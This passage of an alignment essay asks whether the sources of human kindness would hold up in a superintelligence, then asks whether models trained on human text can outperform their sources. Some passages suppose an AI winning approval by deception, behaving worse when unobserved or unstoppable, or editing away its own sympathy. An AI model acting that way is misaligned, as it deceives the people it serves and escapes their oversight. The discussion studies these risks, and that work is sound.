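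Variation between people shows that there is room for improvement between a typical person and the kindest person we know of. If a machine as kind as the kindest people would be good enough, that might be all a developer needs. But the commenter wanted to scale kindness to whatever level a superintelligence requires, which could be well above anything people have reached, and variation between people doesn't show that there is room for improvement beyond that point.

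### What data would tell the two cases apart

If kindness levels off, people should crowd together near the top. In the toy model without a limit, every extra standard deviation (SD) adds 25 points. In the model with a limit, the first SD above average adds 23 points, the second 15, the third 7 and the fourth 3. So we should compare fairly kind people with extremely kind people, rather than look at the overall spread. Redwood Research suggests the same comparison for skills, and finds that the best AI researchers seem to be much better than the good ones, which is a reason to think their skill doesn't level off within the human range.

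This is harder to do for kindness, because the scale itself can create crowding. If a questionnaire is too easy, people's scores will bunch up near the maximum. People can give away at most all their money, and they can safely give away only one kidney, so counting kidneys won't show which of two donors cares more. Eyesight doesn't have this problem because we can measure it as an angle, but we have no equally good unit for caring.

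We could also test larger groups. If kindness has no limit, the kindest of a million people should be about 1.6 SDs kinder than the kindest of 1,000, whereas close to a limit there would be almost no difference. But records are partly luck. Max Grossmann calculates that the best of 1,000 draws will be between 2.68 and 4.05 SDs above average 95% of the time. If the first group contained someone at 4.05, we would need about 24,000 people before we could expect to match them. Secretariat's record in the 1973 Belmont Stakes lasted more than fifty years, which may be because racehorses are close to a physical limit or because one exceptional horse came along early.

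The best test would be to change a suspected cause and see who improves. Glasses help people with poor sight a great deal but do almost nothing for someone with 20/10 vision. If a programme that taught people to notice suffering made unkind people much kinder but had no effect on very kind ones, either kindness levels off or the effect of noticing suffering does. If everyone improved by the same amount, it would probably be possible to be at least somewhat kinder than the kindest people are now.

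But we can't infer very much room for improvement even from the differences between people. Redwood Research warns that returns could shrink sharply just beyond the level of the best humans, without any sign of this among humans.

### Nobody has been observed with more than human power

Even if kindness had no limit, another problem would remain. The kindest of 1,000 people with ordinary human power might not be the kindest if all 1,000 became vastly more powerful.

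The correction for imperfect measures applies here as well. Kindness at human levels of power is an imperfect measure of kindness at superhuman levels, and the correlation $r$ between them can't be measured because nobody has had that much power. If $r$ is 0.9, choosing the best of 1,000 gains 2.9 SDs of kindness at superhuman levels. The gain falls to 1.6 SDs if $r$ is 0.5, and to nothing if $r$ is zero.

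The average might also fall. Someone three SDs kinder than average may still behave badly if great power makes the average person monstrous. Suppose people behave well whenever their kindness exceeds the temptation they face, with both measured in SDs above average kindness. If temptation in ordinary life is at 2, the kindest person in 1,000, at 3.24, behaves well. But if vast power raised the temptation to 8, even the kindest person alive, at 6.4, would behave badly. (The thresholds of 2 and 8 are made up.) Whether power has this effect depends on why people are kind, and the answer may be different for each motive.

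In this example, it would matter a great deal whether kindness can exceed the human range, even though everyone above 2 behaves equally well in ordinary life. A person's conduct can look perfect when their kindness could still be much greater, or when it is only just strong enough to resist the temptations people normally meet.

### Variation points to causes that someone could change

The argument is much stronger as a reason for research. Because some people are kinder than others, some causes of kindness must differ between them, and someone who found those causes might be able to change them on purpose. If everyone were equally kind, we couldn't learn what makes people kind by comparing them.

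Training could achieve far more than choosing among existing people. John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) points out that selection can never find anyone better than the best person who exists. The number of people you have to search also grows very quickly when you want several traits at once. If one person in 1,000 is kind enough and one in 1,000 is honest enough, and the two traits are unrelated, only one in a million is both. Training doesn't have this problem in principle, because teaching two traits takes roughly as much effort as teaching each one separately.

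tsvibt (2022), in *The power of selection*, works out how large the difference can be. If a trait is the sum of $k$ equal and independent causes, and you can choose the best of $n$ for each cause separately, then the expected gain is

$$\sqrt{k} \times E_{\max}(n).$$

Suppose that 25 such causes add up to kindness. If we combined the highest value found among ten people for each cause, the result would be $5 \times 1.54 = 7.7$ SDs above average. The kindest of all eight billion people would be at about 6.4. So we could exceed everyone alive without raising any single cause above the level found in an ordinary group of ten people.

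This is a much stronger argument for room above the human range than the variation alone, but it depends on the effects of the causes adding together. If kindness levels off, as in $K_2$, all this work would only raise the score from 96, for the kindest person in 1,000, to just under 100. The causes might also interfere with each other. For example, someone who feels other people's pain very strongly might be less able to help if they also worry a lot.

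Finding the causes of kindness would be worthwhile even if kindness has a limit. Glasses let millions of people see nearly as well as those with the best eyesight, but they don't let anyone see as well as an eagle. Some eagles see about twice as much detail as we do with eyes of the same basic design, so this limit is specific to human eyes. If kindness is similar, developers could hope to make AI systems reliably about as kind as the kindest people, but going further would require a change that comparing people could not reveal.

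Either way, they would need a good test of kindness to tell whether a change had worked. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* suggests that this is one reason schools and companies do so little real training, because once they have a test, it is usually cheaper to select people with it. Wentworth added in the comments that training at least leaves more chances to check the results and try again.

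## Judging the parts of human value formation one at a time

One person may be kind because cruelty is risky, and another because they feel sorry for people. Great power makes cruelty less risky, but it doesn't obviously make anyone less sorry. This difference supports the point in the 2022 exchange that some subprocesses are easier to rule out than others. Nobody in the thread sorted them, but four questions do most of the work:

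1. What does the part do?
2. What condition does it depend on?
3. Does that condition survive a large gain in capability?
4. If not, can something else take its place?

A shopkeeper might weigh goods honestly because his customers could otherwise go to the shop across the road. If he gets rich enough to buy that shop, competition no longer keeps him honest. An inspector could then do so, unless the shopkeeper can also afford to bribe the inspector.

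We can answer all of these questions without knowing anything about the shopkeeper's brain. If he were honest because cheating made him ashamed, we would need to know how wealth affects shame, which is much harder to find out. In general, we need less information to judge a part of value formation that depends on a person's surroundings than one that depends on how their mind works.

### Cooperation among people of similar power

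People often cooperate because the other side can hit back or refuse to deal with them again. Suppose two neighbours each earn 3 in every season they trade. One of them could steal instead and earn 5 that season, but the other would then stop trading, and the thief would earn only 1 in each later season. If $\delta$ is how much the thief values next season relative to this one, trading is at least as good when

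$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So a reasonably patient neighbour has no reason to steal. But if the victim is too weak to resist, the thief can take 5 every season instead of getting 3, so stealing pays more however patient the thief is.

Equal power fails the third question because a superintelligence could presumably take what it wanted from people. Several AI systems of similar power might restrain each other, but that would give them a reason to bargain with each other, not necessarily with people. So we can reject equal power as the basis for a superintelligence's kindness even though we don't know how people's values form.

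Habits that people learn among equals might still last after they stop being equals. The original worry was about someone all-powerful since birth, but a machine could learn while weak and become powerful later. Whether its habits would last depends on how the learner works, so we can't determine this from the payoffs.

### Insurance against becoming weak

The commenter who raised the worry about power also described a more selfish route to decency. A strong, healthy person might one day fall ill and suffer under rules that favour the strong, so they have a reason to support a norm that everyone counts equally. That norm may also protect people who have never been strong.

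Let $p$ be the chance of becoming weak, $L$ the loss from being weak without protection, and $C$ the cost of following the norm while strong. Following it pays when

$$pL > (1-p)\,C.$$

If $C$ is 1 and $L$ is 20, the norm is worthwhile for anyone with more than about a 5% chance of becoming weak. It isn't worthwhile for a system whose chance is 0.1%, unless the system has far more to lose. If $L$ were 10,000, the system's expected loss would be 10, and the norm would be worthwhile. A superintelligence that feared a stronger rival might be in that position.

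But being kind to people protects a weakened system only if whoever is strong by then follows the same norm, and a rival might not. The commenter also thought that how such norms spread depends heavily on chance. A norm among powerful AI systems might never extend to people.

The human evidence gives this part little support. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a theory, based on how people manage risk, which predicts that poorer people will be more generous because they need each other's help more. The meta-analysis found that richer people were slightly more generous. The correlation between class and helpful behaviour was 0.065 when other people could see the behaviour and only 0.016 in private. Richer people can also afford to give more, so insuring against risk may still have some effect, but it can't be the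 main reason people are generous.

### What power does to people's concern for others

Psychologists have tried to measure whether power makes people care less about others, and the usual answer is that it does. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review, cites studies in which power reduced empathic concern and made people worse at reading others' emotions, though some of this research has not held up well.

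In a well-known experiment from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, participants drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Those prompted to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly from their own side, which suggests that they were thinking less about how others would see it. FORRT's entry of the same name in an atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again in person and with online samples from the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned the expected way. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which includes the no-effect value of 1.

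How a person draws an E also has little to do with kindness. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled experiments on helping, giving and cooperating from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. It compared people whom researchers had made to feel powerful with people they had made to feel powerless. The powerful group was less helpful by 0.08 standard deviations, a tiny difference that was not statistically significant. Results varied greatly from study to study.

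Whether anyone was watching seemed to matter much more.

| Could others see the act? | Number of results | Effect of feeling powerful, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | +0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| No | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

If this is right, it is worrying, because a very capable system could do a great deal unseen. The direction of the pattern is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Four of the ten results for visible acts come from an unpublished thesis and a journal article whose experiments have identical group sizes and identical shares of women, so the results may include the same participants twice. The list of individual studies also gives several negative effects beside intervals that contain only positive numbers.

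The power in these experiments is also slight compared with ruling a country. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* describes one common method, in which participants write about 200 words on a time when they controlled someone else, or when someone controlled them. Those in the first group only recall having power, and that power may have been as minor as supervising an intern.

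Other experiments give people real control over money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, leaders chose how much they and their followers would be paid, and some choices increased the leader's pay while reducing the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders made more corrupt choices when they had more followers and when they had more freedom to choose. PsyPost's *Power can corrupt even honest study finds* reports that less honest leaders were more corrupt at first, but that high honesty scores didn't protect people from corruption over time. These experiments avoid a problem with studying real rulers, who may have sought power because they were already corrupt.

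A similar experiment looked at thinking and behaviour separately. *Does power corrupt the mind*, an account from the business school CEIBS, says that the researchers randomly made 177 of 445 students leaders, with one or three followers and three or four ways to divide the money. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind* (2019) reports that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, while leaders with more options had more scope to act selfishly. The second result may not show that power changed anyone, because a fourth option could let people do something they would have done anyway.

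Some evidence points the other way. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), participants in powerful roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to help or to prevent harm when doing so would damage their reputations. Someone who doesn't depend on others' approval risks less by doing an unpopular good deed. Among another 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more when their giving was anonymous, which is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues' figures for unseen acts suggest.

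The claim that power makes people stop caring therefore seems too simple. Control over others makes some selfish acts easier, and people take advantage of that. But in all of these experiments the researchers could end the participants' power at any time, so none of them shows how people would behave if nobody could take their power away.

### Sympathy, parents, pets and vegans

Sympathy makes us care about another person's happiness or suffering for its own sake. It doesn't obviously depend on equal power, and commenters in 2022 offered parents, pet owners and vegans as counterexamples to the claim that it does.

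Parents are the clearest counterexample to the claim that care always requires equal power. A newborn can't fight back or repay anyone, yet most parents sacrifice a great deal to care for it. But parents care about their own child in particular, and their love often doesn't benefit other people's children.

Pets show that similar feelings can extend to other species, but they are a less comforting example, because people choose pets for traits they like, neuter them, and decide when they die. A superintelligence could be as fond of us as we are of our cats and still leave us with very little say in our lives.

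Vegans come closest to what people would want from a superintelligence, because many of them give something up for animals they will never meet. A vegan in the thread traced their own concern to parental instinct and said they saw animals as morally equal to human children. One person's account can't confirm this explanation, and most people who have parental instincts eat meat. The same commenter pointed out that developers need to produce only one mind that cares about weaker beings, not a whole civilisation, so vegans can be useful examples even though they are rare.

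These cases show that care can survive a large difference in power, though not whether it would survive an unlimited one. They also don't show that sympathy would reach far enough. *Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality* examines a task that measures how generosity falls as the other person becomes more distant. A common way to describe the fall is

$$v = \frac{V}{1 + kN}$$

where $v$ is how much money someone would give up so that another person gets a fixed sum, $N$ is that person's place in a list of those closest to the giver, and $V$ and $k$ differ from one giver to another. With $V = 80$ and $k = 0.05$, which are illustrative values, someone would give up about $76 for the closest person on the list and about $13 for the hundredth. If people came very far down a machine's list, its sympathy for them would be real but too weak to matter.

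More capability might help. A better model of other minds would let a learner recognise suffering that people overlook, which would give a mechanism like Byrnes's better guesses about feelings to work with. But a more capable learner would also have more ways to satisfy the drive without benefiting anyone. People become fond of dolls and cartoon animals, and a powerful system might satisfy the same drive by filling the world with contented-looking faces that don't belong to anyone with feelings.

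Sympathy therefore passes the third question with respect to power, but how far it extends and to whom remain uncertain. Developers might replace the human version with one that fades less with distance, but they would first have to know how sympathy works.

### Wanting approval and fearing punishment

Approval and punishment keep people in line when others can find out what they did and respond to it. Comparing how people act when seen and unseen tests this part of value formation most directly. Zhu and colleagues also found that feeling powerful made people 0.72 standard deviations more helpful when an appeal stressed what the helper would gain, but not when it stressed the benefit to others.

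Fear of punishment fails the third question for much the same reason as equal power does. The threat of punishment can't deter a system that can hide its actions or resist anyone who objects. Stronger overseers, perhaps other AI systems or tools for inspecting what a network is computing, could replace human ones for a while. But they would have to keep up with the system they oversee, and finding out too late that they hadn't would be dangerous.

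Past good behaviour may not be much evidence of future good behaviour either. In a later argument about alignment, one commenter was reassured that people rarely seem decent for 25 years and then turn on those around them. Another replied that hardly anyone has the chance to gain enormous power by doing so, and that if everyone had a button that gave them the world after 25 years of pretending to be lovely, some people would surely press it. The same commenter added that developers would like to know how an AI system behaves when nobody can stop it, but they aren't testing that as long as they can stop it.

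The desire to be liked is harder to dismiss than the fear of punishment, because people can want to be liked by those who have no power over them, as a king may care very much what his servants think of him. If a superintelligence wanted people's honest good opinion, it would have a reason to treat them well. But deception can also win approval, as the robot hand showed, and a sufficiently capable system could change people to make them easier to please. So the desire to be liked could survive the loss of equal power and still produce the wrong behaviour.

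### Values learned through language and culture

People also learn what to value from stories, arguments and the words their community uses. A commenter on shard theory argued that most human values are socially constructed over a long time, and that children absorb them largely through language. Innate drives give words like "cruel" their first meaning, and language then extends them. A toddler who dislikes seeing another child cry can grow up to oppose torture in a country they have never visited.

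The commenter thought developers should start with language. A language model has already learned a great deal about how people judge actions, so developers could use its judgments as a reward when training the system to act. One advantage is that people often express better values in what they write than in what they do.

This part depends on the learner both understanding moral language and treating it as a reason to act. Understanding should improve with capability, but motivation might not. A con artist, for example, can understand honesty without being moved to act honestly. Anthropic's experiments with documents about good behaviour suggest that text can affect what a system does as well as what it knows, at least at current levels of capability.

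People also change their principles to suit their circumstances. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval (2012), who first asked people what would be fair in three economic games. They found that people adjusted their principles to suit their situation and actions as much as they adjusted their actions to suit their principles. A more capable reasoner would presumably be better at finding excuses. People who make excuses have friends and critics who may object, while a superintelligence might have nobody whose arguments it needed to take seriously.

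A model's moral judgments will also contain mistakes, so if they are used as a reward, a system that searches hard for highly rated actions will tend to find ones the judge overrates. Reinforcement learning could gradually erode values that a model learned from text. But language is unusually easy to replace or add to, since people can choose which texts to use, write new ones, and train several judges that make different mistakes. These problems are not enough to rule out learning values from language.

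### Could a system change its own social rewards?

One commenter in the 2022 exchange thought that every part based on social feelings had the same weakness, which is that these feelings can be manipulated. People already do this, for instance by taking MDMA to feel more love or by giving soldiers drugs that make killing easier. An AI system could presumably adjust its own social feelings far more easily.

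The reply was that people do this for the sake of other goals. Someone who loves their friends wouldn't take a pill that made them want to murder those friends, because they would judge the pill by their current values. If all of a system's goals came from prosocial rewards, it would have no reason to remove them.

That is a good answer to the claim that any capable system would discard its kindness, but a real system would probably have other goals too. Training also rewards it for finishing tasks, and sympathy sometimes interferes with that. Even a purely kind system could have a reason to feel less. Surgeons learn not to feel every patient's pain because they operate better that way. A system might reduce its sympathy for an equally good reason and then care less about restoring it.

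The commenter also raised accidental change. Suppose a system revises itself 1,000 times, and each revision has a 99.9% chance of leaving its kindness intact. The chance that its kindness survives all of them is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

To raise that to 99%, each revision would have to be safe about 99.999% of the time. A system with the goal of staying kind could check its revisions and undo bad ones, as long as it could still detect them. The objection leaves sympathy possible but adds a condition that ordinary human life hardly tests, because people can't rewrite their own brains.

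### Does one good part suffice, or are all of them necessary?

We can conclude little about human value formation as a whole from rejecting fear of punishment until we know how the parts fit together. If any one part can produce good conduct on its own, the whole scales as well as its best part, so ruling out scaling requires ruling it out for every part. If all the parts are necessary, the whole scales only as well as its worst part, so one part that fails to scale is enough to rule it out for the whole.

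The following figures are invented, and "times as capable" is only a rough way of speaking.

| Part | Works until the learner is this many times as capable as a person | Chance that it works in a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power | 2 | 1% |
| Insurance | 10 | 5% |
| Approval and punishment | 5 | 5% |
| Sympathy | 1,000 | 40% |
| Language and culture | 100 | 50% |

If the parts are alternatives, good conduct lasts until the learner is 1,000 times as capable as a person. If all of them are necessary, it ends at 2. The chances differ even more. Assuming that the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

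$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.5) \approx 0.73,$$

while the chance that all five work is

$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.000005,$$

or one in 200,000. Two people could agree about every part and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the structure.

The parts of human value formation are closer to alternatives than to joint requirements. A parent can love a newborn without the two having equal power and without any hope of the child's approval, so caring doesn't need every part at once. Ordinary good deeds also tend to have several reasons, each of which would be enough. Someone might return a lost wallet out of sympathy for the owner, or because they'd be embarrassed to be caught keeping it.

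But a superintelligence would have to treat everyone well, including people it had no special bond with, and a single part may not be enough for that. Sympathy alone tends to favour whoever is close or appealing, while a system with only learned principles may understand kindness very well without wanting to be kind. If good conduct needs both parts but none of the others, it lasts until the learner is 100 times as capable as a person, and the chance of success is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. This mixed structure seems the most realistic for the kind of care people would want from a superintelligence.

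Assuming independence is also optimistic when people are relying on a backup. A system that could rewrite itself might damage its sympathy and its principles in the same revision. If five alternatives each had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 67% if they were independent, but only 20% if they always succeeded or failed together.

The calculation for alternatives also assumes that a part does no harm once it stops working. A desire for approval that has turned into a talent for deception could do damage that sympathy can't prevent. People can't choose which drives they are born with, but a developer might be able to leave this one out of a machine. Leaving it out is risky because the parts may depend on each other during development, even if they don't later. If children learn whom to sympathise with partly by noticing what others approve of, a machine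 that never cared about approval might not develop the right kind of sympathy.

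## Whether learning from human examples stops at human performance

A child who learns the word "cruel" from other people's stories begins by copying how they use it, and a language model begins in much the same way, since its first training consists of predicting text that people mostly wrote. This suggests an argument for a ceiling on skill that needs no theory of the brain:

1. A language model learns to copy what people write.
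2. A pupil who only copies a teacher can't do better than the teacher.
3. So a language model can't do better than the people who wrote its training text.

The second premise seems to fit a pupil who copies one teacher better than it fits a language model. A pupil who copies her violin teacher perfectly will play exactly as well as he does, and if she slips she will probably play worse. But a language model learns from text by millions of people, who know different things and make different mistakes. It is also trained to predict what comes next in their writing, which isn't quite the same as copying them.

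### Predicting a writer and being one

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The person who wrote it only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first, so to predict what comes next it has to factor the number. With primes hundreds of digits long, the list would still be easy to write, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the factors on an ordinary computer.

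Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used lists like this to argue that predicting text can take more intelligence than producing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) Ordinary writing contains milder cases, such as the results section of a paper. Scientists get the results by running the experiment, but a model has to predict them from the earlier sections. A writer may also spend a week on a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per fragment. Yudkowsky compared a good predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes and act them out without being equally prone to them.

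This is a good reply to the first premise. The training loss falls as predictions improve, so training keeps rewarding improvement even after the predictions are as good as a person's. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies to people who dismiss language models as mere predictors of the next word. It argues that, on the level where this is true, people are predictors too, much as Pope described them to Filan. Nobody thinks that this description limits what people can do.

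Yudkowsky also claimed that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. Being a human also includes tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as guessing what others will do, so its difficulty isn't capped at human ability either. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had retreated to the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task, which is true. Another granted that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to how low a particular network's loss will get. The network might run out of weights or data while it is still worse than people.

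A model trained to predict text can also be capable of better work than it produces. If a text begins like a weak student's essay, the best prediction is that it will continue like one. Refuting the claim that such models stop at human performance therefore requires getting one to answer better than its sources did.

### How a copy can beat every original

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model that scores higher than every one of the experts who produced its training data. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the experts, $\hat f$ the trained model, and $R$ the average score on a set of test questions. The model transcends its experts if

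$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i).$$

These "experts" need not be skilled. A model that learned chess from beginners could transcend all of them and still lose to an average club player, so transcendence is a weaker achievement than beating skilled people.

Pure copying doesn't produce it, at least when every expert is equally likely to answer every question. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ the average of the probabilities that the experts give it:

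$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

The copying argument is correct if the model draws its answers at random from these probabilities, because its score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best one.

But users can change how a language model draws its answers with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescales them all to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Close to zero, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, which is the one a majority vote of the experts would choose.

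Take three experts who answer yes-or-no questions, are each right 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

When two experts say yes and one says no, a model trained on their answers gives "yes" a probability of two-thirds. At a temperature of 1, it answers "yes" two-thirds of the time, and over many questions it is right 70% of the time, like each expert. At a temperature of 0.1, with the same weights, it answers "yes" 99.9% of the time and scores very nearly 78.4%.

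If eleven independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. If three such experts always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time and the model gains nothing. If the three share one answer on half the questions and work independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time. Voting can even lower accuracy. When three independent experts are each right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

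### Chess lessons from weak players

The idea of transcendence comes from an experiment with chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess site, and trained separate small models, each with 50 million weights, on the games of players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. The models were given only the written moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish on weak settings, whose strength on Lichess the researchers had measured.

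At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. If these ratings work like Elo ratings, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% of the points. At a temperature of 1, the models didn't surpass the players they were trained on.

Lowering the temperature improved the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing sensibly for a while and then blundering. Different players blunder differently, so a vote removes most of the blunders.

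The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too alike. In common positions, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. Better players make fewer careless mistakes for a vote to cancel, and they may share their remaining mistakes with nearly everyone at their level. Canceling mistakes this way therefore seems to help less as the players improve, and a rating of 1,500 is still far below a grandmaster's.

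### Combining what different people know

Cancelling independent errors is one way for a model to transcend the experts it learns from. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more, choosing the right expert for each question and combining knowledge that no single expert has in full. The researchers tested all three in an invented world so that they could control exactly what each expert knew. They kept the structure of a large database of real facts but replaced the names with fictional ones. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about this world's people and places, and the researchers trained language models on these paragraphs.

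To test whether errors cancel out, they gave each expert the truth about a fixed share of the facts and a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. Voting made things worse when experts were right 40% of the time, but it helped here because these questions had many possible answers. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the true answer and the other 80 split their votes among many false ones, so the true answer usually got the most votes.

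Choosing the right expert can work even if people share misconceptions, provided they write more about what they know. Imagine a chemist and a lawyer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If the chemist writes 80% of the text about chemistry and the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law, a model that copies the mixture is right in each field

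$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

of the time. It beats both of them at a temperature of 1, without any voting. If both wrote equally about everything, it would score 70%, and if they mostly wrote about each other's field, 58%.

Abreu and colleagues prove a general version. For experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_x(a)$ be how well $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ the chance that text about $x$ comes from $a$. A model that copies the mixture can transcend both only if, on average over the test questions,

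$$\big(r_x(a) - r_x(b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big) > 0.$$

People who know a subject better than others must tend to write about it more. In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and had experts write more often about the areas they knew. Each expert knew 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy in both.

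Combining different experts' knowledge was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Arlo was born in Vessia, and another knows that Vessia's currency is the dren. Neither can say which currency people use where Arlo was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion weights, on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples in which one expert had joined two facts. When asked to join facts from different experts, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. More varied wording raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step ("Arlo was born in Vessia") raised it to over 60%.

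The model failed most of these questions even though it had learned nearly all the individual facts needed to answer them. Writing out the intermediate step helped because it split a question that no expert could answer into two questions, each of which at least one expert could answer.

These experiments refute the claim that a model can never outperform whoever produced its training examples, but their design limits what else they show. The researchers chose errors that were random, or experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, and real writers may not fit either pattern. Every correct answer was also already in the training text, either whole or in two parts. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. The chess researchers likewise warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

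### Training without a teacher

AlphaZero avoided the copying argument altogether, because it had no human examples to copy. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and a network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before moving, AlphaZero uses the network to search through possible continuations, and the search produces improved move probabilities $\pi_a$. When the game ends, the result $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small penalty for large weights, training then lowers

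$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

The first term in AlphaZero's training loss improves the network's estimate of who will win, and the second brings its first guess about a move closer to what it found by searching. Better first guesses improve the next search, whose results are then used to train the network further, and the cycle repeats. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

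An earlier experiment with Go showed that, past a certain point, copying experts more closely wasn't the way to play better. In 2017 DeepMind trained one network on the games of human experts and another, for AlphaGo Zero, only through self-play. The network trained on human games predicted experts' moves more accurately, but the self-taught one played much better.

Reinforcement learning brings some of this to language models when the score comes from an automatic check, because nobody has to demonstrate a solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, software tests and programs that verify proofs. But unlike AlphaZero, these models have already learned from human text when this training begins, and researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take them from there.

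### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current training of this kind mostly brings out abilities that were already present. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each model $k$ attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then on average

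$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An invented example shows why $k$, the number of attempts per problem, matters. Before training, a model solves problems A and B on 2% of attempts each. After training, it solves A on 80% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 2% to 40%. With 256 attempts, its average score falls from 99% to 50%, because the untrained model would almost certainly solve each problem at least once, while the trained model still fails on B.

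Yue and colleagues found this pattern on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because one base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly. The trained model's solutions were also ones the base model was already likely to write, although the team checked this on only two problems.

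The way the training works helps explain the result. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a weight that depends on how its score $r_i$ compares with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and the failures get about −0.4, so training strengthens whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The hardest problems, where a new idea would help most, are the ones that teach it least.

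Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this obstacle. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to about twenty of these, followed by reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. So the range of problems a model can solve isn't fixed, but this method again used a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions widened its range.

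*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that, without a teacher, reinforcement learning can make a model better at small steps it can already do, and that the model then joins these steps into solutions it couldn't have produced before. To take invented figures, if a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it will complete a 30-step solution about once in 4.5 million attempts, so for practical purposes it can't solve the problem. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will complete the long solution 21% of the time.

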